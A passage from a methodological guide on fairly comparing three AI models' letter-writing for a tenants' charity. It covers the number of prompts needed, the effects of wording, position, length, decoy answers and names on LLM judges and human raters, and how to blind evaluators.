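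The caseworker needs far fewer prompts to tell A from C. The number of comparisons needed falls roughly with the square of a model's lead over 50%. If A beats C 95% of the time, its lead is 45 points, nine times as large as a 5-point lead, so the caseworker needs about 1/81 as many comparisons, or roughly eight. With eight prompts, A has a 94% chance of winning at least seven, which would happen only 3.5% of the time if the two models were equally good. Separating A from B still takes hundreds of prompts, though an evaluator who has just seen both beat C in a few may expect the same few to be enough.

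Marks lead to the same conclusion. With the variances above and one answer per prompt, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 5 prompts to detect a gap of 3 marks and about 440 to detect a gap of 0.3. Asking each model for five answers per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed for the smaller gap to about 157, but the caseworker has to mark 785 letters from each model instead of 440.

Choosing prompts carefully doesn't remove the need for many of them. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested several methods for picking a few questions that would rank models as the full benchmark does. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method reached 80% accuracy in ordering pairs of models 3.5 points apart. Separating models with similar scores often took 250 questions, and with that many, random selection did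 about as well as the other methods.

Most people comparing letters will never collect hundreds of verdicts, and they may not need to. If 40 varied prompts don't reveal a preference, model A probably doesn't win 75% of the time. The charity can then reasonably choose on price, though it can't conclude that the models are equal.

### How much the wording matters

Some researchers argue that even many prompts can mislead if each is tried in only one wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to benchmark questions that kept their meaning, such as adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The most damaging change to individual words also lowered the scores of commercial models across six benchmarks, by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points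 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

The 63% figure is less serious than it sounds because it counts any change in the order of six models, even a swap between two nearly equal ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance in the models' output. Ordinary rephrasing had little effect on most models. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by only 0.4 points, although GPT-5's fell by 5.7.

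Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies came from crude scoring, which could miss a right answer given in an unexpected form. They tried 12 versions of the instructions on six benchmarks and scored most of the answers in two ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the usual automatic method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each option. With this method, the rankings of four open models under different wordings had an average correlation of only 0.30. When a judge read the models' answers instead, the correlation was 0.92. On MATH, where the automatic scoring already recognised equivalent answers, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

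That convincingly explains the most dramatic results, but not everything. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, using a judge raised the correlation for the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 of these questions and found that it was right on all 12 wordings or wrong on all 12 for only 52% of them.

When a judge scores the answers, the results can also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried five equivalent versions of the instructions. When judges marked factual answers as right or wrong, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, depending on the version. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the ranking never changed.

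For the caseworker, the choice of task probably matters more than the exact wording of the prompt, as long as they read the letters properly instead of searching for a set phrase. But A and B are so close that even a small effect from wording can reverse their order, so it is worth trying two or three natural wordings on a few prompts. If the verdict changes, the caseworker should report that instead of choosing a favourite wording.

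A small test is unlikely to identify the best wording for a prompt. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, compared 20 wordings for each of three small models. They repeated the comparison on five random samples of 200 questions, and between three and five different wordings came first. The caseworker could easily spend an afternoon tuning the prompt for each model and end up with wordings that did well only by chance.

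### Choosing the prompts

A good prompt is hard enough to separate the models. If A and B succeed independently, each 95% of the time, only one of them succeeds on about 10% of prompts. If each succeeds half the time, that share rises to 50%, but it falls again when the prompts are too hard for both. For the charity, a request with a missing date, a partly repaid deposit and a landlord who has already replied once is more likely to show a difference than a request for a simple reminder. The harder request should still be typical of what tenants bring.

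The caseworker should choose the prompts before seeing any answers. Suppose A and B are equally good and the caseworker tries five prompts, with no ties. There is a 97% chance that A wins at least one, so anyone who can choose which prompt to publish can nearly always make A look better. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested about 40 instructions per task on six small embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. By giving one model its best instructions and the others their worst, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen could put any of the six first. Even when the other models kept their default instructions, one model rose from fifth place to third. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that worked. It can happen without any intention to cheat, they note, because people naturally report the prompt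 that worked best.

Well-known tests are a poor choice because a model may have seen them, along with good answers, during training, or its developer may have worked on them specifically. Changing the details helps, as when Willison asked for a flamingo on a unicycle after the pelican on a bicycle. The charity's own cases are better still, if they are unpublished and the caseworker removes tenants' personal details.

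Choosing a prompt because one of the models failed it is also unfair. Suppose A and B each write a bad letter 10% of the time, by chance. If the caseworker picks a prompt that A failed last week and reuses that letter, A is certain to have a bad letter, while B has a 90% chance of writing a good one. Asking A for a new letter removes that unfairness if the failure was bad luck. But if A has a real weakness with, say, joint tenancies, the comparison will still give that weakness too much weight. The caseworker can keep prompts that A failed in a separate list and use them to check whether a new version has fixed the problem.

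The simplest way to avoid these problems is to draw prompts at random from real requests. The charity could sort last month's requests by subject and draw from each in proportion to its share of the total, so if a third of the requests are about repairs, a third of the prompts are too. The caseworker should drop a prompt only for a reason they could give without seeing the answers, such as a missing document, and replace it with the next one drawn on the same subject.

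## How to present the answers to the evaluator

Once the caseworker has three letters for each prompt, they have to decide whether to read them all together or two at a time, in what order, and with or without the original formatting. They also have to decide whether to give marks, a ranking or just a favourite. C's letter will usually come last whatever they decide, but the gap between A and B is small enough for the presentation to change which one wins.

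### All three together or two at a time

Reading all three letters together saves time and makes omissions easier to spot. A reader may not notice that B's letter sets no date until they see that A's does. *MENLO* (2025), a study of answers in 47 languages, found that judges graded an answer much more reliably when they saw it beside a rival answer than when they saw it alone, even with three graded examples to guide them.

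Pairs offer the same advantage, and they keep C's letter out of sight while the caseworker compares A with B. This helps because a weak answer can change how an evaluator judges two strong ones. One way is contrast, which makes A's and B's letters look better beside a poor one. If they deserve 8.2 and 7.9, they might get 8.7 and 8.4 next to C's. The gap between A and B stays the same, but both models seem better value for money than they are.

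Language models used as judges don't all behave this way. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) had six models rate the truthfulness of the same answers on a five-point scale, once alone and once after statements from six named people. On questions about common misconceptions, four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, tended to rate an answer lower after correct statements and higher after wrong ones, as contrast would predict. Mistral-7B did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed. Correct statements nearly doubled the estimated odds of a higher rating from Mistral-7B and cut them by more than a quarter for Gemma-2-9B.

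The statements were short claims the researchers had made up, and the model being rated saw them before writing its answer, so a full letter from C could have a different effect. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a judge is immune, or that averaging several judges solves the problem. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average and still distort each judge's verdicts.

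Evaluators also tend to spread their marks over the whole scale, however good or bad the answers are. Suppose a caseworker always gives the best letter 10 and the worst 1. If the caseworker reads only A's and B's letters, A gets 10 and B gets 1. If C's letter is included, A still gets 10, but B gets 9.2 and C gets 1. The gap between A and B shrinks from 9 marks to 0.8, although their letters haven't changed. Nobody spreads marks this far, but a milder version of this effect could easily hide a gap of 0.3.

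*Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) measured this with 187 sources of speech, mostly synthetic voices, that listeners had rated together on a five-point scale. In that test, only 2 of the 55 pairs among the top 11 differed significantly. When new listeners rated those 11 alone, with a similar number of ratings per voice, 25 pairs did. The lowest-rated of the 11 lost 1.28 points. Listeners still gave high marks more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

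One weak letter is a much smaller change than 176 extra voices. Varadhan and colleagues also saw no sign that their very poor anchor affected other scores, so the effect on three letters may be slight. Even a slight effect would make A and B harder to tell apart, and leaving C's letter out of that comparison has no downside.

### When C helps one frontier model against the other

Contrast and stretching affect A and B in much the same way, but C can also help one of them against the other. Suppose A's letter sets a date for a reply and B's is warmer. C's letter also sets a date but is worse than A's in every respect, so it beats B's letter on one point and A's on none. That can make A's letter look like the safe choice. This is the attraction effect, in which a third option helps the option that clearly beats it. The similarity effect would instead help B, because C's letter resembles A's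 and so takes votes mainly from A.

Early experiments on language models looked for the attraction effect. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose between products described by price and quality, then added a decoy that was worse than one of the products in both respects. The results were mixed. With the decoy, Flan-T5 chose the product it was meant to help 20 percentage points more often when that product was the cheaper one, but 18 points less often when it was the more expensive one.

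Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found a more consistent effect. In one of their examples, one nurse has three years' experience in one skill and six in another, while a second nurse has six and three. A third nurse, with two and five, is worse than the first in both skills but better than the second in one. Adding such a candidate made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more likely to pick the candidate who was better than the added one in both skills. This happened for every job tested except mechanical engineer with GPT-4. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all six orders of the candidates, so position doesn't explain the result, and the effect persisted when the prompt included a warning. Candidates who were worse than both rivals at everything had little influence, which suggests that a baseline that is worse than both models at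 everything is fairly harmless.

More recent evidence favours the similarity effect over the attraction effect. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested a commercial model that sorts texts, such as questions to a bank, by giving each possible label a probability. They registered their predictions before making nearly 300,000 calls to the model. They took the right label and its strongest rival, then added a third label. When the third label was similar to the wrong one, it drew probability from it and raised the log odds of the right label by 0.10, enough to turn an even chance into 52.5%. The attraction effect would have lowered those odds. However, a label similar to the right one had no detectable effect, and choosing a label for a bank query is a different task from judging letters.

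*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the three-way design. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 prompts, and four judges repeatedly chose their favourite from sets of three answers. In some sets, the third answer came from a close relative of one of the other two models; in others, it came from an unrelated model of similar strength. Over all prompts, the added relative took votes mainly from the model it resembled, shifting the log odds by 0.10 in favour of the other model (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within individual prompts, the shift was only 0.03, with an interval that included zero, though two of the four judges showed a clear effect.

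Part of the overall shift may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts, rather than from a change in how a judge sees a given set of answers. Either cause distorts a count of favourites over many prompts by the same amount. The evidence from human raters is weaker. In an older dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, Bakshi and colleagues found a clear shift for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

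The attraction experiments described each option with two numbers or qualifications, which makes it obvious when one option beats another on both. That is rarely obvious with letters, so similarity is probably the greater risk here. A third answer can also affect the comparison in ways that neither effect predicts. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one of them. The order of the two remaining answers reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, more often when the replaced answer came first. Some of those reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

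### Marks, a ranking or one favourite

Naming one favourite is the quickest way to judge three letters, and it is the riskiest if C comes from A's family. Suppose the caseworker reads all three letters for 100 prompts and would rank them like this:

| Best to worst | Prompts |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 |
| B, A, C | 42 |
| C, A, B | 15 |
| C, B, A | 3 |

The caseworker prefers A's letter to B's on 55 of the 100 prompts, and prefers each of them to C's on 82. But if the caseworker records only a favourite, A comes second, with 40 prompts to B's 42 and C's 18. A loses more prompts to C than B does because C writes in A's style, so when that style suits the prompt, C's letter is sometimes slightly better than A's and becomes the favourite instead. If C's 18 prompts had come from A and B in proportion to their 55 to 45 split, A would have kept 45 and B 37.

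This example is more extreme than the average result in the experiment with three-answer menus. A shift of 0.10 in the log odds would cut A's share of the votes for A and B from 55% to about 52.5%, which halves its lead but doesn't reverse it. The shift in the example is about two and a half times as large. The risk of a reversal also depends on how often C wins. A far baseline that wins two prompts out of 100 can't reverse a lead of ten, but a near baseline from A's family might.

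A full ranking avoids this problem, because the caseworker can still count how often A's letter ranks above B's. The ranking should allow ties, because an evaluator forced to rank C against a related A will often be guessing. Bakshi and colleagues report that people on Chatbot Arena called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models.

Judges are harder to sway when they score each answer alone than when they choose between two. Tripathi and colleagues took the losing answer in each pair and had a model rewrite it in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering tone, without changing its facts. Four open-weight judges changed their preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% when they scored each answer alone. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the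 time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons.

Part of that advantage probably comes from scores missing small differences, including real ones. Rajput and colleagues found a similar trade-off when their model rated each label with a separate yes-or-no question. Adding labels no longer had any real effect on the others, but the model chose the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. Together, this result and the gains in *MENLO* are a good argument for reading A's and B's letters side by side, giving each a mark, and then saying which is better or that they tie. Giving marks discourages the caseworker from exaggerating a trivial difference, and the direct choice records small preferences.

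### Which answer comes first

If A's letter always comes first, the caseworker can't separate A's quality from the advantage of its position. Position affects some judges much more than others. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model judges, the newest from April 2026. When every pair is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge should pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points off, and Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off. Swapping the order changed 9% of the typical judge's verdicts on a set of conversations and 17% on a harder set of problems.

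Those averages may understate the problem for A and B. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), judges rely on position most when the answers are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges chose between summaries of similar length and content. Swapping the order changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout.

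You can't correct for this by learning which position a judge favours, because the same judge can favour different positions in different tests. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order for 329 pairs of summaries, and for 273 of those it chose the second summary both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary more strongly than GPT-4o-mini did in *BayesJudge*, but was only 4 points from an even split in Norman and colleagues' test.

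The layout of the prompt explains some of these differences. In the summary study, three of the four judges tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article, which was the second when the article came after the summaries and the first when it came before them. The fourth judge, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the second summary in both layouts.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times. Repeating the comparison in the same order is no substitute. Qwen 3 8B was the judge most biased towards one position in Norman and colleagues' test, yet it was among the most consistent when it was given the same pair again in the same order.

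Suppose a judge compares A and B in both orders on each of the charity's 40 prompts. On two prompts it calls a tie both times, and on six its verdict changes with the order. The charity can count all eight as ties in the win rate, but it should report the six separately, because they show only that the judge can't reliably separate the two letters, while a repeated tie is a stable verdict. Leaving out these eight prompts would keep mostly the easy comparisons and make the judge look more decisive than it was.

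Letting a judge call a tie doesn't necessarily make it more consistent. In the summary study, adding this option to an ordinary comparison increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, often because the judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. When judges compared the summaries on one criterion at a time, combining the option with a written analysis of each summary reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%. But judges then called 51% to 67% of pairs equal in both orders, and picked the same winner in both for only 9% to 29%. The researchers did not test whether those verdicts agreed better with human readers.

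A person can't reread two letters in the opposite order as if for the first time, so the caseworker can toss a coin for the order on each prompt. A week later, they can repeat ten comparisons in reverse order to see how many verdicts change. Random order stops position from favouring either model, but any position bias still pulls win rates towards 50%. If the caseworker picks the first letter regardless of quality on 30% of prompts, and A would otherwise win 60% of the time, A will win only 57%.

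Three answers, A, B and C, can appear on one screen in six orders. Rotating through ABC, BCA and CAB puts each answer in every position once, but A still comes before B in two of the three orders. Using all six orders equally often removes that imbalance.

### Length and formatting

The evidence is mixed on whether judges favour longer answers. In the summary study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons when the models wrote freely, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the models revised their summaries to a fixed length, the slightly longer one won 57%. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was no higher than about 0.01 for any of the 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the freely written summaries in the summary study.

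Newer judges can't fully explain the difference, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b as judges. The task probably matters more. A longer summary can include more of the article, so some of the preference for length may be justified. *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements* (2025) reports a small test in which models had to reply with only the necessary code, and judges picked the longer answer just 15% to 20% of the time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges also differ on the same task. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, while a model trained specifically to score answers showed little preference for them.

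The evaluator can check this by counting how often the longer of A's and B's letters wins. If it wins 75% of the time and A usually writes more, A may be ahead because its letters are longer. The simplest precaution is to put a word limit in the prompt, as the charity did, and treat exceeding it as a fault. Models often miss such limits. In the summary study, between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the requested length, depending on the model. Having the model revise a letter until it fits makes the comparison of content fairer, but the caseworker should do this only if they would also do it in practice, because otherwise they are judging letters that tenants would never receive.

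Headings, bold text and source labels can sway an evaluator without making the answer better. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges pairs of equivalent answers, one of which included what looked like citations. GPT-5.5 chose that answer 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude and 47.2% for DeepSeek. The judges seemed to respond to the appearance of a source rather than to the extra words. On pairs where the answer with citations was worse, telling GPT-5.5 not to reward citations reduced how often it chose that answer from 50.5% to zero.

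Removing all formatting prevents this but also removes real differences in quality, since a clear layout can help a landlord find the sum and the date. The caseworker should keep whatever the landlord would see and remove the rest, such as a model's opening remark that it is happy to help. All three letters should appear in the same font and on the same kind of page, so that one doesn't show stray asterisks where another shows bold text. Plain text is better if the charity only wants to compare content, for example because it pastes every letter into its own template.

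### A default for three models

For most three-way comparisons, the evaluator should compare A with B first, without seeing C. They read the two letters side by side, mark each out of ten, and say which is better or that they tie. They then do the same for A and C, and for B and C. A caseworker should see the letters in random order, and a judge should see each pair in both orders. If the caseworker only has time to read all three letters at once, they should rank them, with ties allowed, instead of naming a favourite, and the six possible orders should appear equally often.

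Anyone who has already judged the letters three at a time can run a small test of whether C made a difference. They compare A's and B's letters on 20 prompts, first without seeing C's letter and then with it beside them, and each time say only which of the two is better. Because C can't receive a vote, any change comes from its presence and not from vote splitting. Putting C's letter first gives it the best chance of showing an effect, since a third option had more influence in that position in tests by Tripathi and colleagues and by Rajput and colleagues.

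Some verdicts will change between runs even without C, so the evaluator also needs to repeat the comparison without C. For a judge, that makes 120 calls (20 prompts in two orders under three conditions). If four verdicts change when C's letter appears and three change on the repeat, C probably has little effect, though 20 prompts could miss a small one. If nine change when C appears and eight of those move from A to B, chance is unlikely to explain this (p = 0.04), and the evaluator should rely only on the verdicts without C.

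## Human evaluators: expectations, interests and blinding

Even if the caseworker reads the letters in random order and keeps C's out of sight, what they know about the models can still affect their verdict on A and B. People tend to call this a lack of objectivity, a phrase that covers three different problems. An evaluator may want one model to win, expect it to win, or be unable to judge the task.

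Suppose the caseworker persuaded the charity to pay for a year of A. If B's letters are better, the caseworker will have to explain the purchase, and so has a reason to find B's warmth unprofessional. Another caseworker may not care which model wins but has read that A leads most rankings. That caseworker may take an odd sentence in A's letter for a deliberate choice and the same sentence in C's letter for a mistake. A third has no stake and no expectations, but doesn't know the rules on deposits and misses that B's letter gives the landlord the wrong deadline.

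Hiding the models' names helps with the first two problems, as long as the evaluator can't recognise a model by its style. It doesn't help when the caseworker doesn't know the rules, but ignorance usually makes two letters look more alike instead of favouring either model. It can favour one model if the caseworker judges the letters by something else, such as how confident they sound, and that model always sounds more confident.

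### Why a small bias matters most between A and B

Suppose the letters from A, B and C deserve 8.0, 7.8 and 5.0, and a caseworker who likes one of the frontier models gives that model's letter an extra half mark.

| Gap | Deserved | With 0.5 added to A | With 0.5 added to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| A − C | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| B − C | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

A bonus of b for A raises both A − B and A − C by b and doesn't change B − C. The half mark makes A's lead over C look a sixth larger, which hardly matters, but it makes A's lead over B look three and a half times as large. If the caseworker likes B instead, the half mark puts B ahead of A.

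C comes last in every column. Ranking it there shows that a caseworker can tell a good letter from a poor one, but not that they are fair to both A and B, since an employee of A's developer would probably rank C last too.

As with any consistent preference, using more prompts doesn't remove this bias. With 500 prompts and the variances used earlier, a biased lead of 0.7 would have a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.9, which excludes the true lead of 0.2.

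Bias can also work against C. If the caseworker takes half a mark off C's letters because they know it is the cheap model, A's and B's leads over C both grow by 0.5 and the gap between A and B stays the same. The charity could then pay for a frontier model it doesn't need. This risk is realistic, given how harshly listeners scored recordings they knew were anchors.

To measure the bias, the charity can swap the names. One group of caseworkers sees the letters under the right names, and another sees the same letters with A's and B's names exchanged. If the name "A" is worth b marks more than the name "B" and the true gap is g, then

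gap with the right names = g + b

gap with the names exchanged = g − b

The average of the two gaps is the true gap, g, and half the difference between them is the bias, b. With gaps of 0.7 and −0.3, g is 0.2 and b is 0.5. This assumes that a name has the same effect whichever letter it is attached to. The charity should tell the second group about the swap afterwards. If the charity only wants to choose a model, hiding the names is simpler.

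### What happens in clinical trials without blinding

Most of the evidence on how much blinding matters comes from medicine, where researchers have compared assessors who knew which treatment a patient received with assessors who didn't. They usually report a ratio of odds ratios, which is the unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one. An odds ratio below 1 means the new treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome, so a ratio of odds ratios below 1 means the unblinded results were more favourable to the new treatment.

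*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 24 studies of how flaws in trials affect their results. When blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same subjective outcome in the same trials, the odds ratios from unblinded assessors were on average 0.64 times those from blinded assessors (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). If a treatment did nothing and half of the patients in each group remained ill, a bias of that size would lead unblinded assessors to record only 39% of the treated group as still ill.

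The effect disappeared when Page and colleagues pooled four studies that mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones (ratio 1.01, 0.90 to 1.13). This offers limited reassurance to anyone comparing letters, because the quality of a letter is largely a matter of judgment.

Unblinded assessors don't always favour the new treatment. They did in most trials that measured the time until a subjective outcome, with a ratio of 0.73. But in a few trials that compared a new pill for an eye infection with the established drip of the same drug, the ratio was 1.33, in favour of the drip. The interval (0.98 to 1.82) just includes no effect. If the effect is real, the assessors may have expected the drip to work better.

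Savović, Turner and colleagues later examined 2,443 trials in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (2017) and found a ratio of 0.87 for trials with absent or unclear blinding. The ratio was 0.83 for both subjective outcomes and deaths. Assessors can hardly misjudge whether a patient has died, so some of the difference probably has another cause, such as the care patients received.

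Subjective outcomes differed mainly in how much the bias varied. Savović and colleagues call the size and direction of this bias unpredictable. Together, their estimates imply that a lack of blinding could multiply the odds ratio in a single trial by anything from about 0.5 to 1.5.

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found no average effect of blinding. For subjective outcomes, the ratio of estimated effects in trials with unblinded assessors to those in trials with blinded assessors was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), and the most subjective outcomes showed no clear sign of greater bias. Moustgaard and colleagues accept that blinding may matter less than people think. However, they compared different trials, which could differ in other ways, and they still recommend blinding.

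Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 such studies in *The impact of blinding on trial results*. The ratio for unblinded assessors was 0.82 in comparisons between trials and 0.86 in comparisons within the same trial. Pitre and colleagues had more confidence in the second figure.

The within-trial comparisons deserve the most weight here because they come closest to having people judge the same letter with and without a name on it. They suggest that the bias is real, but its size and direction vary too much for a reader to correct an unblinded comparison by subtracting a standard amount from the winner's score.

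### How people react to models' names

Experiments with AI models also show that a description can change people's opinions without changing the quality of the work. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six GPT and Claude models to use on three tasks, including writing a message to apply for a sales job. An introductory page either described the model truthfully or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. For example, some people using GPT-3.5 believed they were using GPT-5.

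Before using the models, people rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average if they thought it was stronger than it really was, and at 4.79 if they thought it was weaker. Using the models narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually had, not on how it was described. Frequent chatbot users were no less affected by the descriptions than people who rarely used chatbots.

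Each person used only one model, so the study doesn't show how much a model's name would affect a choice between two letters shown side by side. Morabito and colleagues extend their criticism to public leaderboards based on people's preferences. That criticism applies less to Chatbot Arena, which hides the models' names until people have voted, than to comparisons that show the names.

The descriptions also changed how people worked. When inventing funny acronyms, people who thought they had a stronger model sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions were about twice as close to the model's own wording. A caseworker who knows which model they are prompting might likewise give up on C early but keep prompting A until it produces a better letter. Hiding the models' names from the people who later judge the letters wouldn't correct for that.

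A label such as "small" or "efficient" alone may put C at a disadvantage. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) reports an experiment in which 365 people chose between a large model and an energy-efficient small one. Those who chose the small model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower, which Klesel and Messer call a placebo effect. The participants chose their own model, though, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

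*The human-authorship halo* (2025) comes closer to the name-swapping test. People comparing literary passages by a human and an AI chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 61.5% of the time when it was labeled as the human's. If the two labels had equal and opposite effects, people without labels would have chosen the AI's passage about 55% of the time. The correct label would then have turned a slight preference for the AI's passage into a slight preference for the human's. The names of two AI models may have a weaker effect than labels that distinguish a human from an AI.

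Evaluators who can't see the models' names sometimes contradict a model's reputation. In the blind votes that Contra Labs collected from designers, Google's Gemini 4 Argon won only 20% of its comparisons and came 16th out of 17, four places behind Gemini 4 Carbon. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated replies by GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Reddit users to 50 real requests for advice. The Reddit users' replies served as a kind of weaker baseline, and both models clearly beat them. But the experts scored the older GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on nearly every quality, and rated the two about equally when choosing the best reply overall. Neither project repeated its test with the names visible, so neither measured how much the names would have mattered.

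### People can defend a choice they didn't make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that asking evaluators to explain their choices is a good safeguard against bias. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers, picked the better one in each pair and then explained their choice. On a fifth of the pairs, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected.

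People failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One person chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

This doesn't mean the original choices were random. Some people who didn't report a swap still described the merits of the answer they had really chosen. The texts were unfamiliar, and the page showed only one answer at a time. A caseworker who knows deposit law would probably notice more. Even so, a fluent explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of what decided the verdict, so the caseworker should note their reason while both letters are in front of them. The charity also can't count on evaluators to notice if someone mixes up the files.

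### How to blind the comparison

Blinding takes two people, the caseworker who judges and a colleague who prepares the letters:

1. The caseworker writes down what makes a good letter before either of them has seen one.
2. The colleague gives each model the same prompt, with the number of attempts fixed in advance, and keeps the original answers.
3. The colleague removes the models' names and any phrases that identify them, and keeps a record of each change.
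4. The colleague shuffles the letters again for every prompt, gives them random numbers and keeps the key.
5. The caseworker records a verdict and a reason for every comparison.
6. The caseworker guesses which model wrote each letter, and only then does the colleague reveal the key.

The criteria for a deposit letter might be that it states the sum, sets a date for a reply, makes no threats and stays under 200 words. The caseworker should also decide which criteria matter most before reading the letters. Otherwise they can give the most weight to whatever their favourite did well, perhaps without realising it.

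In the third step, the colleague should remove only what gives the author away, such as an opening line in which the model introduces itself, and shouldn't rewrite A's sentences to sound less like A. Some clues will therefore remain. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models used as judges still favoured their own answers when the names were hidden, probably because they responded to the style. A caseworker who uses A every day may also recognise its letters, so a colleague who rarely uses either model would be a better evaluator.

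Someone working alone can write a short script, or ask a model to write one, that collects the letters and shows them in random order without names. This only works if they haven't looked at the letters beforehand. Anyone who has already compared the letters with the names visible can no longer judge them blind, but they can give unlabelled copies to a colleague and see whether the colleague reaches the same verdict.

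The write-up should describe how the evaluators were blinded, not just state that they were. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials, 18 of which relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported that the assessors were blind to the treatment, but five didn't explain how they were kept blind.

### Checking whether the blinding worked

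Clinical researchers sometimes test blinding by asking assessors to guess which treatment each patient received. *Study Protocol*, the plan for a trial of a treatment for slipped discs, has assessors do this at the end and compares the share of correct guesses with the 50% expected by chance.

The caseworker can do the same for A and B. With 40 pairs of letters, random guessing would give about 20 correct answers, and would give 26 or more only about 4% of the time. The charity should leave C out of this count because, if C's letters are obviously worse, the caseworker will identify them easily and the blinding will look as if it had failed.

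If the caseworker can answer "don't know", researchers can also use the Bang index. For one model's letters, the index is the share the caseworker identifies correctly minus the share they misidentify, so pure guessing gives about 0 and perfect recognition gives 1. If the caseworker sees 40 of A's letters one at a time, identifies 18, mistakes 10 for B's and is unsure about 12, the index is (18 − 10) / 40, or 0.2.

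This index is worth calculating separately for each model and each evaluator. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, the assessors as a group had an index close to 0, but one of them scored 0.27 for patients who had the real treatment and −0.23 for those who had the sham. Someone who tends to guess "real treatment" for everybody would produce that pattern without being able to tell the treatments apart. Another assessor answered "I do not know" every time, which could reflect perfect blinding or reluctance to guess.

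The caseworker can guess correctly which model wrote each letter without recognising either model's style. Suppose they expect A to be better and guess that A wrote whichever letter they prefer. If A wins 60% of the comparisons, 60% of the guesses will be right. Asking what prompted each guess can help show whether style gave the models away. "It set a date for the reply" is a judgment of quality, while "it always ends with the same phrase" is a clue that the colleague could remove next time. The charity can also look at the pairs that the caseworker called a tie, because a preference can't have driven those guesses.

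### Several evaluators

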